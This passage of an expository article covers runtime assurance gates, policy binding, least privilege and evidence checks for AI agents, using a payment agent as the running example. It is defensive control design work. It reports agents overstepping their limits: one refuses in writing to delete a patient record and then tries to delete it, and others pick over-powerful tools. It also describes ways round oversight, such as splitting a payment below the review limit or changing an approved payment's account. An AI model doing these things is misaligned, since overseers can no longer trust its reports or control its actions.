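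The commands themselves are harder to deal with. The car's primary could do only limited damage in half a second, so it was possible to calculate a point for intervention, 56.6 metres. An agent can delete a database with a single tool call, so there is no equivalent distance at which the gate can begin to intervene. A decision module that could not read the car's command had to assume full acceleration, and a gate that cannot read a tool call would likewise have to assume the worst that the agent's credentials permit. The company therefore has to let the gate inspect every consequential call, or restrict the credentials until the worst call they allow is tolerable.

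The gate also has to judge the call itself, whatever the agent says about it. Yu and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four tasks with access to files and code. One agent, told to delete a patient's record "just for fun", refused in writing, but then repeatedly read the database and finally tried to run code that would remove the record. Another agent, on a legitimate task, calculated an average profit correctly and then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns. Newer models have replaced these, and four tasks are too few to estimate how often agents do this. But a gate that relied on the written refusal would have missed the attempted deletion, and one that checked only whether each call was harmful would have allowed the repeated calculations.

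### A gate without equations of motion

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a guard needs a local model, which describes the current situation, and a domain model, which describes how things in it behave. For the car, the local model covers its position and speed, and the domain model covers the physics of braking.

The payment agent's gate has some of both. It has the account balance and can subtract the payment to find the new one. Bensalem and colleagues write that the environments of language-model agents "structurally violate" the assumption of known dynamics on which shields depend. That is fair for most of what surrounds the ledger, though not for the ledger itself, where the effect of a transfer is exact. The company has no equation for working out whether a criminal has taken over a supplier's mailbox, or how long the supplier will tolerate late payment, and it cannot observe either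 directly.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, construct a case in which the gate could have had the missing information. An agent has to keep a database's disks less than 80% full. It finds a backup volume at 95% and decides to clear a folder named "active", which it assumes contains backups still in progress. The folder actually holds the only usable restore points. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it, so to block it a gate would need information about what the files are for. A rule that only requires a backup volume to exist, like the one in a sample contract in the paper, would not prevent the deletion, because the empty volume would still be there.

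Changing the task can reduce the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, so that it no longer needs a guard that can recognise pedestrians. Similarly, the payment agent could be allowed to pay only registered suppliers, into accounts that someone else has confirmed. This works less well for a general-purpose assistant. If a user asks it to rewrite a text, a guard may be unable to tell a non-native speaker improving a letter from a student hiding plagiarism.

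Semantic Quorum Assurance uses the judgement of several language models where there is no formal model. To change a company's cloud infrastructure, an agent submits the exact change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a signed record of what it has observed. Depending on the risk, the system selects two, four or seven validators from different model families and gives them roles such as security auditor or database administrator. The validators can read a prepared copy of the relevant data but cannot change anything. Each casts a signed vote. The gate carries out the change only if the weighted approvals pass a threshold that rises with the risk and no validator in a critical role has rejected the change with high confidence.

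He and Yu tested this on synthetic scenarios they had labelled themselves. A single agent reviewing its own proposals approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones, compared with 34.7% for fixed rules and 0.3% for the full panel. A panel of the same size built from one small model approved 21.0%, so extra votes alone did not help. In a simulation where the validators' errors coincided completely, the full panel's rate rose to 8.4%.

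These figures don't provide the kind of guarantee that Simplex offers, and He and Yu don't claim they do. He and Yu can prove that no change happens without a valid certificate from the panel, if every change passes through the gate and nobody steals the signing keys, but the safety of a certified change remains a matter of probability. They call their system an "analogue" of runtime shields, and by Bloomfield and Rushby's definition it is unassuredly guarded. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that give industrial advice, also disclaims the formal guarantees of verified runtime assurance.

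### Is stopping a safe state?

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a train that halts after a fault. The passengers are late, but the train can stay where it is until someone takes it out of service. When an agent stops, it makes no further calls, but anything it has already started continues. Whether stopping leads to a safe state therefore depends on the task.

**A payment not yet sent.** If the gate refuses the payment of 18,000 euros, the money stays in the account and the invoice stays open, so nothing needs undoing. This is safe for a while, like an aircraft's holding circle, but eventually the supplier may charge interest or stop delivering. The company also has to be sure that the payment hasn't gone out. If the connection fails just after the call, the bank may or may not have received the request. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes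 and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that, in general, an error message from a remote service does not prove that nothing happened. If the agent tries again, the company may pay twice. A bank that stores an identifier for each request can recognise the repeat, but the company cannot create this protection by keeping its own log.

**A change abandoned halfway.** Suppose a supplier switches banks, and the agent has to enter the new account in the supplier register, redirect the scheduled payments and notify the supplier. After the first step, the gate blocks the second because the confirmation of the bank details has just expired. The register now shows the new account, but tomorrow's payments will go to the old one, which the supplier may already have closed. The original and finished arrangements are both acceptable, but the state in between is not. In control engineering, an implicit monitor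 would simulate the backup before letting the first command through. A gate for the agent would similarly have to establish before the first step that it will still permit a way forward or back from every intermediate state, which it cannot do by checking calls one at a time.

Suppose an agent orders oxygen for a hospital, where patients depend on the supply. The stock reading is out of date, so the gate fails closed and no order goes out. Patients continue to use oxygen, so the situation gets worse without any command from the agent. Zabolotnii warns that fail-closed policies can do harm through delayed care, denied service and downtime.

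Nuclear power stations face a similar problem, since an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a limitation system that these stations use between normal control and shutdown. It brings the plant back within a safe range without stopping it, so the shutdown system rarely has to act. The hospital likewise needs a backup that continues the service in a simpler way, perhaps a standing weekly order based on past consumption, or a member of staff who orders by telephone. Either could serve as a true Simplex backup, but someone has to set it up and keep it working.

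He and Yu also call for a "break-glass" procedure that lets people override the gate in an emergency, with strong authentication, logging and a later audit. The override needs strong protection because an attacker who obtains it can bypass every other check.

An open-ended task is unlikely to have a ready, verified procedure that can complete it. *Soteria* (2026) describes a close alternative, in which the system builds a plan and checks it against formal specifications before the agent uses any tool. If a monitor later blocks a call, the agent can use the verified plan to recover. If the system cannot verify the whole plan within a fixed number of attempts, it uses the best partially verified one. The agent then still has a useful fallback, but not the verified backup that Simplex requires.

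### Staging, rollback and compensation

Designers can also make stopping safer by staging the work, which means holding back all outside effects until the whole task has passed its checks. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that keeps the agent's changes to local data reversible and puts its external actions in a queue. The system then validates everything together, including the agent's authority. If the check fails, it reverses the local changes and blocks the queue. For the supplier's change of bank, a failed check would leave the old account in force everywhere. Staging cannot cover a task in which the agent needs a real answer from outside to continue, such as a booking reference.

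Rollback returns data to a saved earlier state. *POLAR* (2026) summarises one such system, STRATUS, which saves a checkpoint for each bounded piece of work and has a separate "undo agent" that reverses the recorded actions. Rollback suits data that the organisation controls, but even then another agent may have used the new account number before the first agent's change is undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's work may require coordination with others.

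Rollback cannot undo some effects, because a company cannot restore a checkpoint of someone else's bank or inbox. The company can only compensate, which means taking a further action to offset the first. The standard scheme is the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. It divides a long transaction into smaller ones, each paired with a compensating action, and runs the compensating actions in reverse order if a later step fails. For a misdirected payment, the compensating action might be a request to return the money. That request would be a new mistake if the original payment never went out, and even a correct request can fail.

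Agents make compensation harder because nobody knows in advance which steps they will take. SagaLLM, one adaptation of the pattern, uses a language model to work out the compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) proposes a log-based method instead, on the grounds that the model may hallucinate a compensating action or its inputs.

Designs also differ on whether compensation needs its own authorization. In the five-plane architecture, authorizing an action also authorizes its compensation, and actions that nothing can compensate require explicit authorization. *Agent libOS* (2026) would instead require separate authorization for any compensation. Automatic permission prevents the gate from blocking a recovery. But refunds also move money, so an attacker who can trigger them may not need the payment tool. A sensible compromise would be to authorize in advance only the recall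 of the same amount from the same recipient, and to send any other compensation through the gate.

Few systems offer any of this so far. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined, and noted that payments and messages often have "no literal undo". For such actions, the most important safeguard is the check made before the agent acts.

### Declared conditions in place of a physical model

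Zabolotnii proposed the Runtime Assurance Contract in September 2026. He regards shields and the Simplex family as its nearest technical predecessors, but notes that they enforce requirements on actions in a "modeled environment". His contract relies on declared conditions instead. For a payment, the gate checks, for example, whether the supplier's details are fresh enough and whether a qualified person has approved the amount. It does not calculate whether the payment leads to a safe state.

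He writes the contract as a tuple of six parts:

$$C_{RA} = \langle \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{K}, \Pi, \mathcal{H}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{G} \rangle$$

- The autonomy boundary $\mathcal{B}$ classifies a proposed action as allowed, subject to review, or denied.
- Component eligibility $\mathcal{K}$ determines whether a particular component, such as a version of a model, may perform the task.
- The transition policy $\Pi$ selects the next move, such as acting, retrying, deferring or stopping.
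- Human authority and capacity $\mathcal{H}$ names who is responsible and sets the conditions under which they can review in time.
- The evidence schema $\mathcal{E}$ prescribes what the system must record at each transition.
- The hard-gate set $\mathcal{G}$ contains the mandatory checks.

In the payment example, the 10,000-euro limit belongs to the autonomy boundary, while the 24-hour rule for bank details would be a hard gate.

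The contract has five invariants:

1. **Authority separation.** A learned component cannot authorize a consequential action or change its own autonomy boundary.
2. **Fail-closed gates.** A mandatory gate that fails or has an unknown result blocks the action.
3. **Confidence asymmetry.** Low confidence may reduce the agent's autonomy, but high confidence does not waive an independent check.
4. **Oversight viability.** If a required review lacks a qualified person, capacity or time, the system defers or stops and never approves automatically.
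5. **Evidence continuity.** A missing transition record is an operational failure, and not something to fill in later.

The first invariant conflicts with He and Yu's Semantic Quorum Assurance, where approval depends on the votes of language models. Zabolotnii objects that if learned guards can authorize actions, nothing fails closed when they are wrong. In reply, He and Yu could point out that their fixed rules let through a third of the unsafe changes. A company can address both points by letting the panel of models block an action but not release one by itself. The models can then catch unsafe actions that the rules miss, but the system will refuse more actions.

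The word "invariant" also has a weaker meaning here than in control engineering. Engineers prove from a model of the machine that it cannot leave an invariant set. Zabolotnii's invariants are rules for a program to follow. A program that follows them allows a consequential action only if the declared conditions hold, but those conditions may be wrong. He leaves the system's owners to derive the conditions from a risk analysis, and he calls the contract a "policy-level formal schema, not an implemented safety guarantee".

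The contract does not supply a backup either. It requires a named owner for the fallback, but that person still has to provide it. Deferring is supposed to hold a safe state, but if the gate defers the hospital's oxygen order and nobody has arranged a standing delivery, the system can satisfy all five invariants while the oxygen runs out.

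## Policy binding: tying a decision to one exact action

Suppose someone phones a supplier to reconfirm its bank details, and at 10 a.m. a reviewer approves a payment of 18,000 euros. While the payment waits in a queue, the agent rereads the invoice, finds a line about a new bank account, and changes the account number in the queued payment. At noon the gate lets the payment through because it is an 18,000-euro payment to a known supplier with an approval attached, and the money goes to an account the reviewer never saw.

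Policy binding ties a decision to one exact action and to the versions of the rules under which the gate judged it. Without it, a gate can accept a payment that appears to comply with every rule but uses an approval given for a different payment. Security engineers call this weakness a gap between time of check and time of use. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) calls for runtime checks that cover the delay between approving an agent's command and running it.

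A policy alone does not close this gap. The rule "Payments above 10,000 euros need a reviewer" covers thousands of payments and doesn't specify which one a particular approval belongs to. Access control determines whether the agent may call the payment tool, perhaps only for certain suppliers or amounts, but both versions of the call could have passed that check. Least privilege is a principle for granting permissions, and *Minimal Oversight* (2026) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 wording: "operate using the least set of privileges necessary". Following it would have kept the agent out of the payroll, but the agent would still have had the payment tool because it needs it for its job. A company can therefore follow the principle strictly and still let an approval cover the wrong payment. It can also bind every payment to its approval while giving the agent far more permissions than it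 needs.

### What authorization languages decide

Companies often write access rules in a language made for the purpose. In Cedar, a rule refers to a principal (whoever is asking), an action, a resource and a context, and either permits or forbids the request. If no rule permits it, the answer is no. Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent, evaluates rules over any structured input and can return more than a yes or no. XACML has four kinds of answer:

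| Answer | Meaning | Example for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | The policy allows the request | An invoice for 8,000 euros from a confirmed supplier |
| Deny | The policy forbids it | An invoice for 60,000 euros |
| NotApplicable | No policy covers it | A tax refund, for which nobody has written a rule |
| Indeterminate | The engine could not reach a decision | The supplier register does not respond |

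A gate that fails closed releases a payment only when the answer is Permit. If a programmer instead makes it refuse only when the answer is Deny, it will release both the tax refund and the payment with the unreachable register, because neither receives a Deny.

All three languages can check the exact account number and amount, and Wu and colleagues do not fault their expressive power. They object that the policy engine's answer alone doesn't establish whether it covers the call that finally reaches the bank, which changes would cancel it, or whether the agent may use it twice. Programmers can add these rules around the policy engine, but two teams that do so separately may make different choices, so the same approval could mean different things in their systems.

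### Policies that depend on the path

To catch a leak such as the database read followed by an outside email, a gate has to take the agent's earlier steps into account. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy $j$ as a function with four inputs:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent with its registered details, $P_i$ is the path of steps it has completed, $s^*$ is the action it proposes next, and $\Sigma$ is what the organisation has recorded about all its agents. The result is the probability that carrying out $s^*$ would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1.

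The agent in the leak example has permission for both steps, so access control returns 0 each time. Kaptein and colleagues propose a policy against leaks that gives every data source a sensitivity level and tracks the highest level the agent has accessed. For an external message, the policy returns that level divided by the maximum on the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, an agent that has read only public price lists gets 0 for its email, while an agent that has read customer records at level 3 gets 0.75 for the same email. These scores come from a scale somebody chose, not from counting leaks, so they are probabilities only in a loose sense. Kaptein and colleagues list the calibration of risk as an open problem and report no experimental results for their framework.

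The organisational state $\Sigma$ matters when a violation involves several agents. In a bank, one agent may advise on a confidential deal while another trades shares. If the adviser opens the deal's files and then delegates a task to the trader, the two can breach the information barrier between advising and trading even if neither agent's own path contains a forbidden step. To detect this, the gate needs a shared record of which agents have accessed each side of the barrier.

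For most policies, a gate can track a few running values instead of rereading thousands of steps. These values include the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps, and whether a person has given approval. Kaptein and colleagues also require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision.

The payment agent could avoid review by splitting the 18,000-euro invoice into two payments of 9,000 euros, each below the limit for paying without a reviewer. Under a path-dependent policy, the gate would add up the payments made against the invoice and require a reviewer for the second.

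A policy that checks the earlier steps in an agent's path still needs to tie each approval to one exact action. One of the sample policies blocks external actions by high-risk agents unless a human approval appears earlier in the path. Under a literal reading, approving the first payment of the morning would also allow all the later ones. Kaptein and colleagues do consider it part of the policy to specify what an approval allows, so a fuller version would have to identify the payment it covers.

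### From a proposed action to a single-use grant

Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company in Chengdu, specify what such a binding must contain. Their profile can sit on top of Cedar, Rego or XACML. Their example is a request to transfer up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, from a company's treasury to Alice, an approved recipient. The request goes through six steps, each of which closes a different gap.

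1. An authorised source turns the request into a structured intent, which fixes the source account, the permitted recipient, the maximum amount and a period of validity. The final action has to stay within it. This closes the gap between request and action, in which an agent's plan can drift.
2. Software fills in every value that affects the transfer: 7,500 USDC, to Alice, with a fee of at most 25 units. It writes the action in a canonical form, so that the same action always produces the same text, and computes a fingerprint of that text. If someone later replaces Alice with Bob, the fingerprint no longer matches. This closes the gap through which the waiting invoice payment acquired a new account number. The step also rules out approving a transfer whose recipient the agent will choose later.
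3. Two policies judge the action. The root policy contains the limits that no one below may override, here a maximum of 10,000 and a recipient on the approved list. The operational policy contains everyday rules, here a maximum of 9,000 and a required number of approvals. Both must permit the action. The operational policy can add conditions, but it cannot remove or reinterpret those of the root policy. This closes the gap between the rules an owner laid down and the rules a department actually runs.
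4. If the answer is yes, the system writes a release contract. This records the action's fingerprint, the versions of both policies, the evidence, the context, the time, the reasoning and the period for which the decision holds. It prevents anyone from presenting an approval for one action, or under one set of rules, as an approval for another. The contract gives no power to act, so an auditor can hold a copy without being able to spend anything.
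5. A separate component checks the contract and issues a grant, which permits this action once. A grant starts as "issued" and ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", and never returns to "issued". This closes the gap through which one approval could pay twice.
6. At redemption, just before the transfer, the system checks again that the action, policy versions, evidence and context are the ones in the contract, that the conditions still hold, and that the grant is unused. It then marks the grant as consumed and makes the transfer in one indivisible step. This closes the gap between decision and effect. Checking again and then paying as a separate step would not be enough, because something could change in between.

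Step 3 has a compact mathematical form. Let $K$ be the root policy, $P$ the operational policy and $\text{Allow}(K,P)$ the set of actions that pass both. Then

$$\text{Allow}(K,P) \subseteq \text{Allow}(K,\varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty operational policy. Whatever the department writes, it can only shrink the set that the root policy allows. This holds for a fixed version of the root policy. Whoever administers the root policy can still replace it with a worse one.

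Wu and colleagues wrote a small program for this kind of transfer and tested it:

- They ran 34 static cases, including malformed requests, forbidden amounts and missing evidence. All produced the expected decision and reason, and a separate checking routine confirmed them.
- They ran 15 checks on the life of contracts and grants, such as tampering, expiry and repeated use. All had the expected outcome.
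- In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to redeem the same grant at the same time. Exactly one succeeded each time.
- In 100 further trials, a revocation raced against a redemption. No transfer went out after a revocation had taken effect.

The tests found one ambiguity during development. The two parts of the program classified an empty recipient field differently, one as a malformed request and the other as a departure from the intent, so the team had to align them.

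Wu and colleagues present the results as evidence that this part of the specification can run, not that it is ready for production. The judging and checking routines share the code that computes fingerprints, so they are not independent implementations. The grants existed only in one program's memory. The tests also cannot establish that the intent reflects what the person wanted, that the evidence is true, or that every route to the money passes through the gate. Only one of the 32 requests succeeded, as should happen with a correctly placed lock, but getting the same result is harder when the money is at someone else's bank.

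### Binding the invoice for 18,000 euros

Under this profile, if the 24-hour rule is in the root policy, a reviewer's approval does not make up for the expired confirmation of the bank details, because approval meets only one of the two conditions. The accounts department cannot waive the 24-hour rule either, because its own rules can only add to the root policy.

Once someone has renewed the confirmation and the reviewer has approved the payment, the gate can issue a grant. What happens next depends on what changes before the payment goes out:

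| Change after approval | Effect |
|---|---|
| Payee: the supplier's parent company replaces the supplier | A different action, which needs a new judgement and a new approval |
| Account: same supplier, new account number | The same, and someone also has to confirm the new account |
| Amount: 17,640 euros after a 2% discount | Also a different action, although the change is harmless |
| Policy version: the company lowers its limit from 50,000 to 40,000 euros | The grant is void, but a new judgement can reuse the approval if the new rules still accept it |

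Because approval covers one exact amount, the discount means the reviewer must be asked again. To avoid this, the company could let the reviewer approve an intent of "up to 18,000 euros to this account" and have software set the final amount before the gate checks it. Wu and colleagues allow an intent to contain such a range, but each contract still covers a single, fully specified payment.

Binding protects only the fields the company includes in the canonical form. If the form contains the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, the altered payment at noon has the same fingerprint as the one the reviewer approved. The form should also include the invoice number. A single-use grant stops the agent from using one approval twice, but not from requesting a second grant for the same invoice, so the gate also needs a record of the invoices already paid.

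The daily limit of 100,000 euros causes a subtler problem because the profile, in its basic form, requires the context to be identical at decision and redemption. If the context includes the running total, every payment invalidates all the other waiting grants. The company could instead record only whether the payment fits under the limit, and check this again at redemption. Suppose it has paid out 70,000 euros and two invoices of 18,000 euros each are waiting. Either fits by itself, but paying the first brings the total to 88,000 euros, so the second no longer fits and its grant correctly fails.

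The indivisible final step is hard to achieve with an outside bank. In their test, Wu and colleagues could put the grant and the transfer under one lock because both were in the same program, but a company and its bank share no lock. The company can mark the grant as consumed just before sending the payment. This prevents a repeat, but if the connection is lost, the company still can't be sure whether the money moved. To close the gap completely, the bank itself would have to check the grant as part of the transfer.

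### Combining policies without loosening them

Most organisations have more than two layers of rules, since the platform, team, user and agent may each have their own. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines how to combine any number of them. It represents a policy's state as seven components: a security profile $p$ from low to very high, the permitted tools $T$, the accessible memory and data $\Theta$, a budget $B$, a rule $Q$ on saving a usable result before the budget runs out, whether a person must approve ($h$), and the records the system must keep ($E$). Two policies combine component by component. The combined policy permits only the tools that both policies permit, $T_1 \cap T_2$, and only the memory and data that both make accessible. Its budget is the smaller of the two, $\min(B_1, B_2)$. It uses the stricter security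 profile and the stricter saving rule, requires a person's approval if either policy does, and requires the system to keep every record that either policy requires.

Suppose the platform lets the agent use the supplier register, the payment tool and email, with a computing budget of 5 euros per task and no approval required. The accounts team permits the register, the payment tool and file export, with a budget of 3 euros, and requires approval. The combined policy permits only the register and the payment tool, with a budget of 3 euros, and requires approval.

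Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as strict as each policy in it, and no stricter than the combination requires. The order of combination makes no difference. They apply the same restriction to delegation. When an agent passes work to another agent, that call may not have more tools, data or budget than the first agent had. The payment agent therefore cannot avoid a ban by delegating to a better-equipped agent, as long as the request goes through the same system.

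Local rules that can only tighten the platform's policy cannot grant exceptions to it. If the platform bans weekend payments, a hospital's purchasing team cannot permit an urgent one. Someone with authority over the platform's policy has to add the exception there, ideally before an emergency.

Tripathi and colleagues also prove that an action passes the gate if and only if it meets every encoded condition and stays under the risk ceiling, so the gate blocks everything the policy forbids and nothing else. This follows directly from their definition of the admissible set, and they state that it does not make the encoded policy complete.

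The gate can also receive wrong facts. Let $c$ be the true context and $\hat{c}$ the context that reaches the gate. Then

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe action allowed}) \leq \Pr(\hat{c} \neq c) + \Pr(\text{unsafe action allowed} \mid \hat{c} = c)$$

If the supplier register is wrong for one payment in 200 and the gate's logic never errs, the bound is 0.5%, and only a more accurate register can lower it. Tripathi and colleagues also separate wrong facts from faulty logic to interpret the failures in their evaluation. The system they tested intervened on 94.8% of the events that violated policy, while agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. Misclassified documents and outdated service descriptions are among the possible sources of wrong facts in the remaining failures.

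### Who writes the policy

Kaptein and colleagues suggest that organisations keep a library of policy templates, since most of the rules they need are simple thresholds. Compliance officers would then not have to write policies from scratch. Templates suit accounts payable, where similar tasks come up every day. But a coding agent may get a different task every hour, which makes it tempting to let the model decide what access it needs.

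*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (May 2026) tests whether models can limit an agent to the permissions its task needs. A model receives a task and a terminal environment, and must state which files the agent may read, write or execute. The AuthBench benchmark has 120 tasks with human-reviewed permission labels. It measures whether the task still succeeds under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds. Frontier models often omitted permissions the task needed and granted others that the task did not use or that exposed sensitive files.

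The models erred both by granting too much and by granting too little, so a developer cannot correct them simply by telling them to be more generous. Longer reasoning did not help, as it made each model more consistent in its own type of mistake. Results improved when the model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then reviewed each entry for justification and sensitivity. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and attacks succeeded less often against every model tested. This method makes a model more useful for drafting a policy, but the results are weak support for letting the draft take effect without review.

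Developers can test a draft policy by experiment. *Aletheia* (2026) deals with rule files in code repositories. An attacker may have written these files to make an agent request excessive permissions. The system runs the task with all the requested permissions, then again with one removed. If both runs pass the functional tests, the removed permission was unnecessary for that task, and the system flags the file as suspicious. A permission the agent rarely needs would also look unnecessary, so the method depends on how well the tests cover the task.

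Other systems derive permissions from the user's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests beyond what the user intended. Under any policy, the agent may find halfway through a task that it needs a file outside its boundary. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) lists three possible responses: forbid access, let the agent ask a person or another agent for an extension, or let it extend the boundary itself and record why.

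If an agent can extend its own boundary, the boundary only records what the agent chose to do. This also breaks Zabolotnii's rule that a learned component must not change its own limits. Asking for permission is slower, but the limit still constrains the agent. Progent, a policy system for agents, similarly accepts narrower policies automatically and requires separate approval for wider ones.

### Least privilege and least autonomy

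Least privilege applies to agents at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five: the tools an agent can see, the current step's need for the chosen tool, the arguments of the call, the data it returns, and the authority passed to sub-agents. At the level of arguments, permission to make one payment to one account is about as narrow as possible.

Permissions can also be limited in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for limiting an agent's capabilities to its current task and adjusting them as the task evolves. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs one file only for the first part of a job. The paper's monitor, PORTICO, withdraws permission to use the file when that part ends. It also removes the option from those the model can select, because otherwise the model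 may keep planning to use the file and have its requests refused.

Agents do not reliably limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

The principle of least privilege does not always identify a single set of permissions. If a task requires reading a calendar, the software may offer one permission that also opens the contacts and another that also opens the mail folders. Neither includes everything the other allows, so both are minimal. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found such ties for 29.8–33.3% of tasks with Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and for 3.2% of tasks with Google's. Ranking permissions by risk level often fails to break the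 tie. Microsoft's own scale, for example, puts a permission that reaches 355 operations on the same level as one that reaches 11. Someone then has to decide whether it is more acceptable to expose the contacts or the mail folders.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one by one also misses what agents can do in combination. An agent with no access to sensitive data may be able to approve someone else's access, or influence another agent that has the permissions it lacks. Applying least autonomy therefore means assessing what authority can arise when an agent's permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence.

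To measure this, Parisel arranges an organisation's resources in a tree and defines a distance between two of them:

$$d = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

$D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. $F$ is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity. If the supplier register belongs to procurement and the payment ledger to finance, only the whole company contains both, so the distance $d$ is at least 0.5. Two resources within finance have a distance of at most 0.25, however sensitive they are, so crossing between departments always counts for more than sensitivity.

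Agent $U$ can influence agent $V$ if $U$ can write something that $V$ reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The analysis draws an arrow from $U$ to $V$ when the largest distance between the resources involved reaches a threshold that the organisation chooses. Suppose one agent registers new suppliers and the payment agent reads both the register and the ledger. With a threshold of 0.5, the analysis draws an arrow from the registration agent to the payment agent. The registration agent's "effective autonomy" then includes making payments, although it has no permission to make them.

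Binding cannot protect against false data entered before the review. If the registration agent enters a thief's account before the reviewer looks at the invoice, the canonical form contains the thief's account, the reviewer approves it, and every later check confirms that nothing has changed. The company needs to confirm the account without relying on the register, for example by calling the number in the original contract.

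Parisel offers least autonomy as an addition to access control. This design-stage analysis can show where a gate or an approval would be worthwhile, but it doesn't block anything. An arrow in the map means that influence is possible under cautious assumptions, not that it has occurred. Because any direct channel between two agents counts as influence in both directions, a company whose agents all communicate with each other may get a map in which almost everything is connected. The map's usefulness then depends heavily on the threshold, which Parisel leaves to the owner of the security policy.

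## Evidence states: what is known when the action is judged

The last of the payment agent's rules requires that someone has confirmed the supplier's bank details within the last 24 hours. A gate cannot observe whether an account really belongs to a supplier. It can only check whether a record of a confirmation exists, where the record came from and how old it is. Wu and colleagues call such a condition an evidence obligation, meaning a policy's demand for evidence of a particular statement before the gate allows an action. An obligation has to specify:

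- the policy it comes from, here the root policy;
- the statement that needs support and what it is about, here that this account belongs to this supplier;
- the kinds of evidence and the sources that count, perhaps only a phone call by an employee to the number in the supplier's contract;
- how fresh the evidence must be, here 24 hours;
- how to combine several pieces of evidence, and what counts as a conflict between them;
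- the version of the rules for classifying the result.

Without these details, one programmer might require a phone call for "bank details confirmed", while another might accept a matching entry in the supplier register.

The policies generate separate obligations for each action. For the transfer of 7,500 USDC to Alice, the root policy requires that she be on the approved list and that the account hold enough money. The operational policy also requires a certain number of approvals. The evidence consists of a statement from the list, a snapshot of the ledger and a record of the approvals.

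### Five states and three gate outcomes

When the gate judges an action, each obligation is in one of five states. Wu and colleagues leave the exact classification rules to whoever adapts their profile to a particular use. For the bank details, the rules might work like this:

| State | Situation | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | An employee confirmed the account three hours ago | Nothing |
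| Missing | Nobody has ever confirmed the account | Obtain a first confirmation |
| Expired | The last confirmation is 30 hours old | Renew it |
| Conflicting | The register and a letter from the supplier give different accounts | Find out which is right, and why they differ |
| Unknown | The database of confirmations does not respond | Repair the connection or try again |

Only the first state discharges the obligation. With $q$ for the obligation, $Ev$ for the submitted evidence, $Ctx$ for the context and $t$ for the time:

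$$\text{Discharged}(q, Ev, Ctx, t) \iff \text{Status}(q, Ev, Ctx, t) = \text{VALID}$$

"Valid" here means only that the evidence meets the obligation. Wu and colleagues say explicitly that their scheme classifies evidence and does not establish whether the statement is true.

The gate could treat the other four states as a single "not valid", since they all block the payment, but the people and programs that have to fix the problem need to know which state applies. A program that requested a new confirmation whenever the state was anything but valid would handle expired evidence correctly, but with conflicting evidence it might replace a sign of fraud with a fresh confirmation. Keeping the states separate also helps identify recurring faults. If obligations keep expiring, the company may have too few people making calls, while repeated unknowns suggest an unreliable service.

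Evidence can fit two states at once, such as expired and conflicting when the confirmation is 30 hours old and a letter names another account. Wu and colleagues therefore require either rules that cannot overlap or a fixed order of precedence, so that two programs with the same evidence assign the same state. They also forbid the state "valid" while a relevant conflict remains unresolved. The company can choose the rest of the order, and would do well to rank conflict above expiry.

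A gate turns the evidence into one of three outcomes. In the Runtime Assurance Contract, Zabolotnii writes them as 1 for pass, 0 for fail and $\bot$ for unknown or not evaluated. A natural way to map the five states to these outcomes is to let valid evidence give 1, missing, expired or conflicting evidence give 0, and the state "unknown" give $\bot$. Under this mapping, the invoice for 18,000 euros gets a 0 because the gate checks for a confirmation in the last 24 hours and the records show there was none. The records don't show whether the account is still correct, but the gate doesn't check that.

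Some gates don't apply to an action. For example, a check on exchange rates is irrelevant to a payment in euros. Zabolotnii lets a system skip such a gate only if the current version of the policy records the gate's scope and the reason for leaving it out. Otherwise a programmer could skip an unanswered check by calling it irrelevant.

### Authentic, current and about something else

Evidence can be authentic and current but no longer apply to the agent or the conditions it is operating in. The trading agent's owner, for example, tested it before the market broke down, so the test report doesn't cover the new conditions. A report can also stop applying when the agent gets a new version of the model or a different set of tools.

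Shajari separates these two requirements in his scheme, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization. A piece of evidence $e$ is valid at time $t$ if it is sound and in date as a document. It is applicable if the current state of affairs, $X_t$, satisfies the assumptions under which it can support a claim. Out of all the available evidence $E_t$, only the pieces that pass both tests are eligible:

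$$E_t^* = \{e \in E_t : \text{Valid}(e,t) \land \text{Applicable}(e, X_t)\}$$

"Valid" has a narrower meaning here than in Wu and colleagues' scheme, where it describes an obligation that the evidence fully meets. Under their rules, the old test report would be out of scope for an obligation about the new model. That obligation would probably count as missing, depending on the company's classification rules.

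An expired confirmation stays expired, but a report about calm markets that is still in date applies again when the market calms down.

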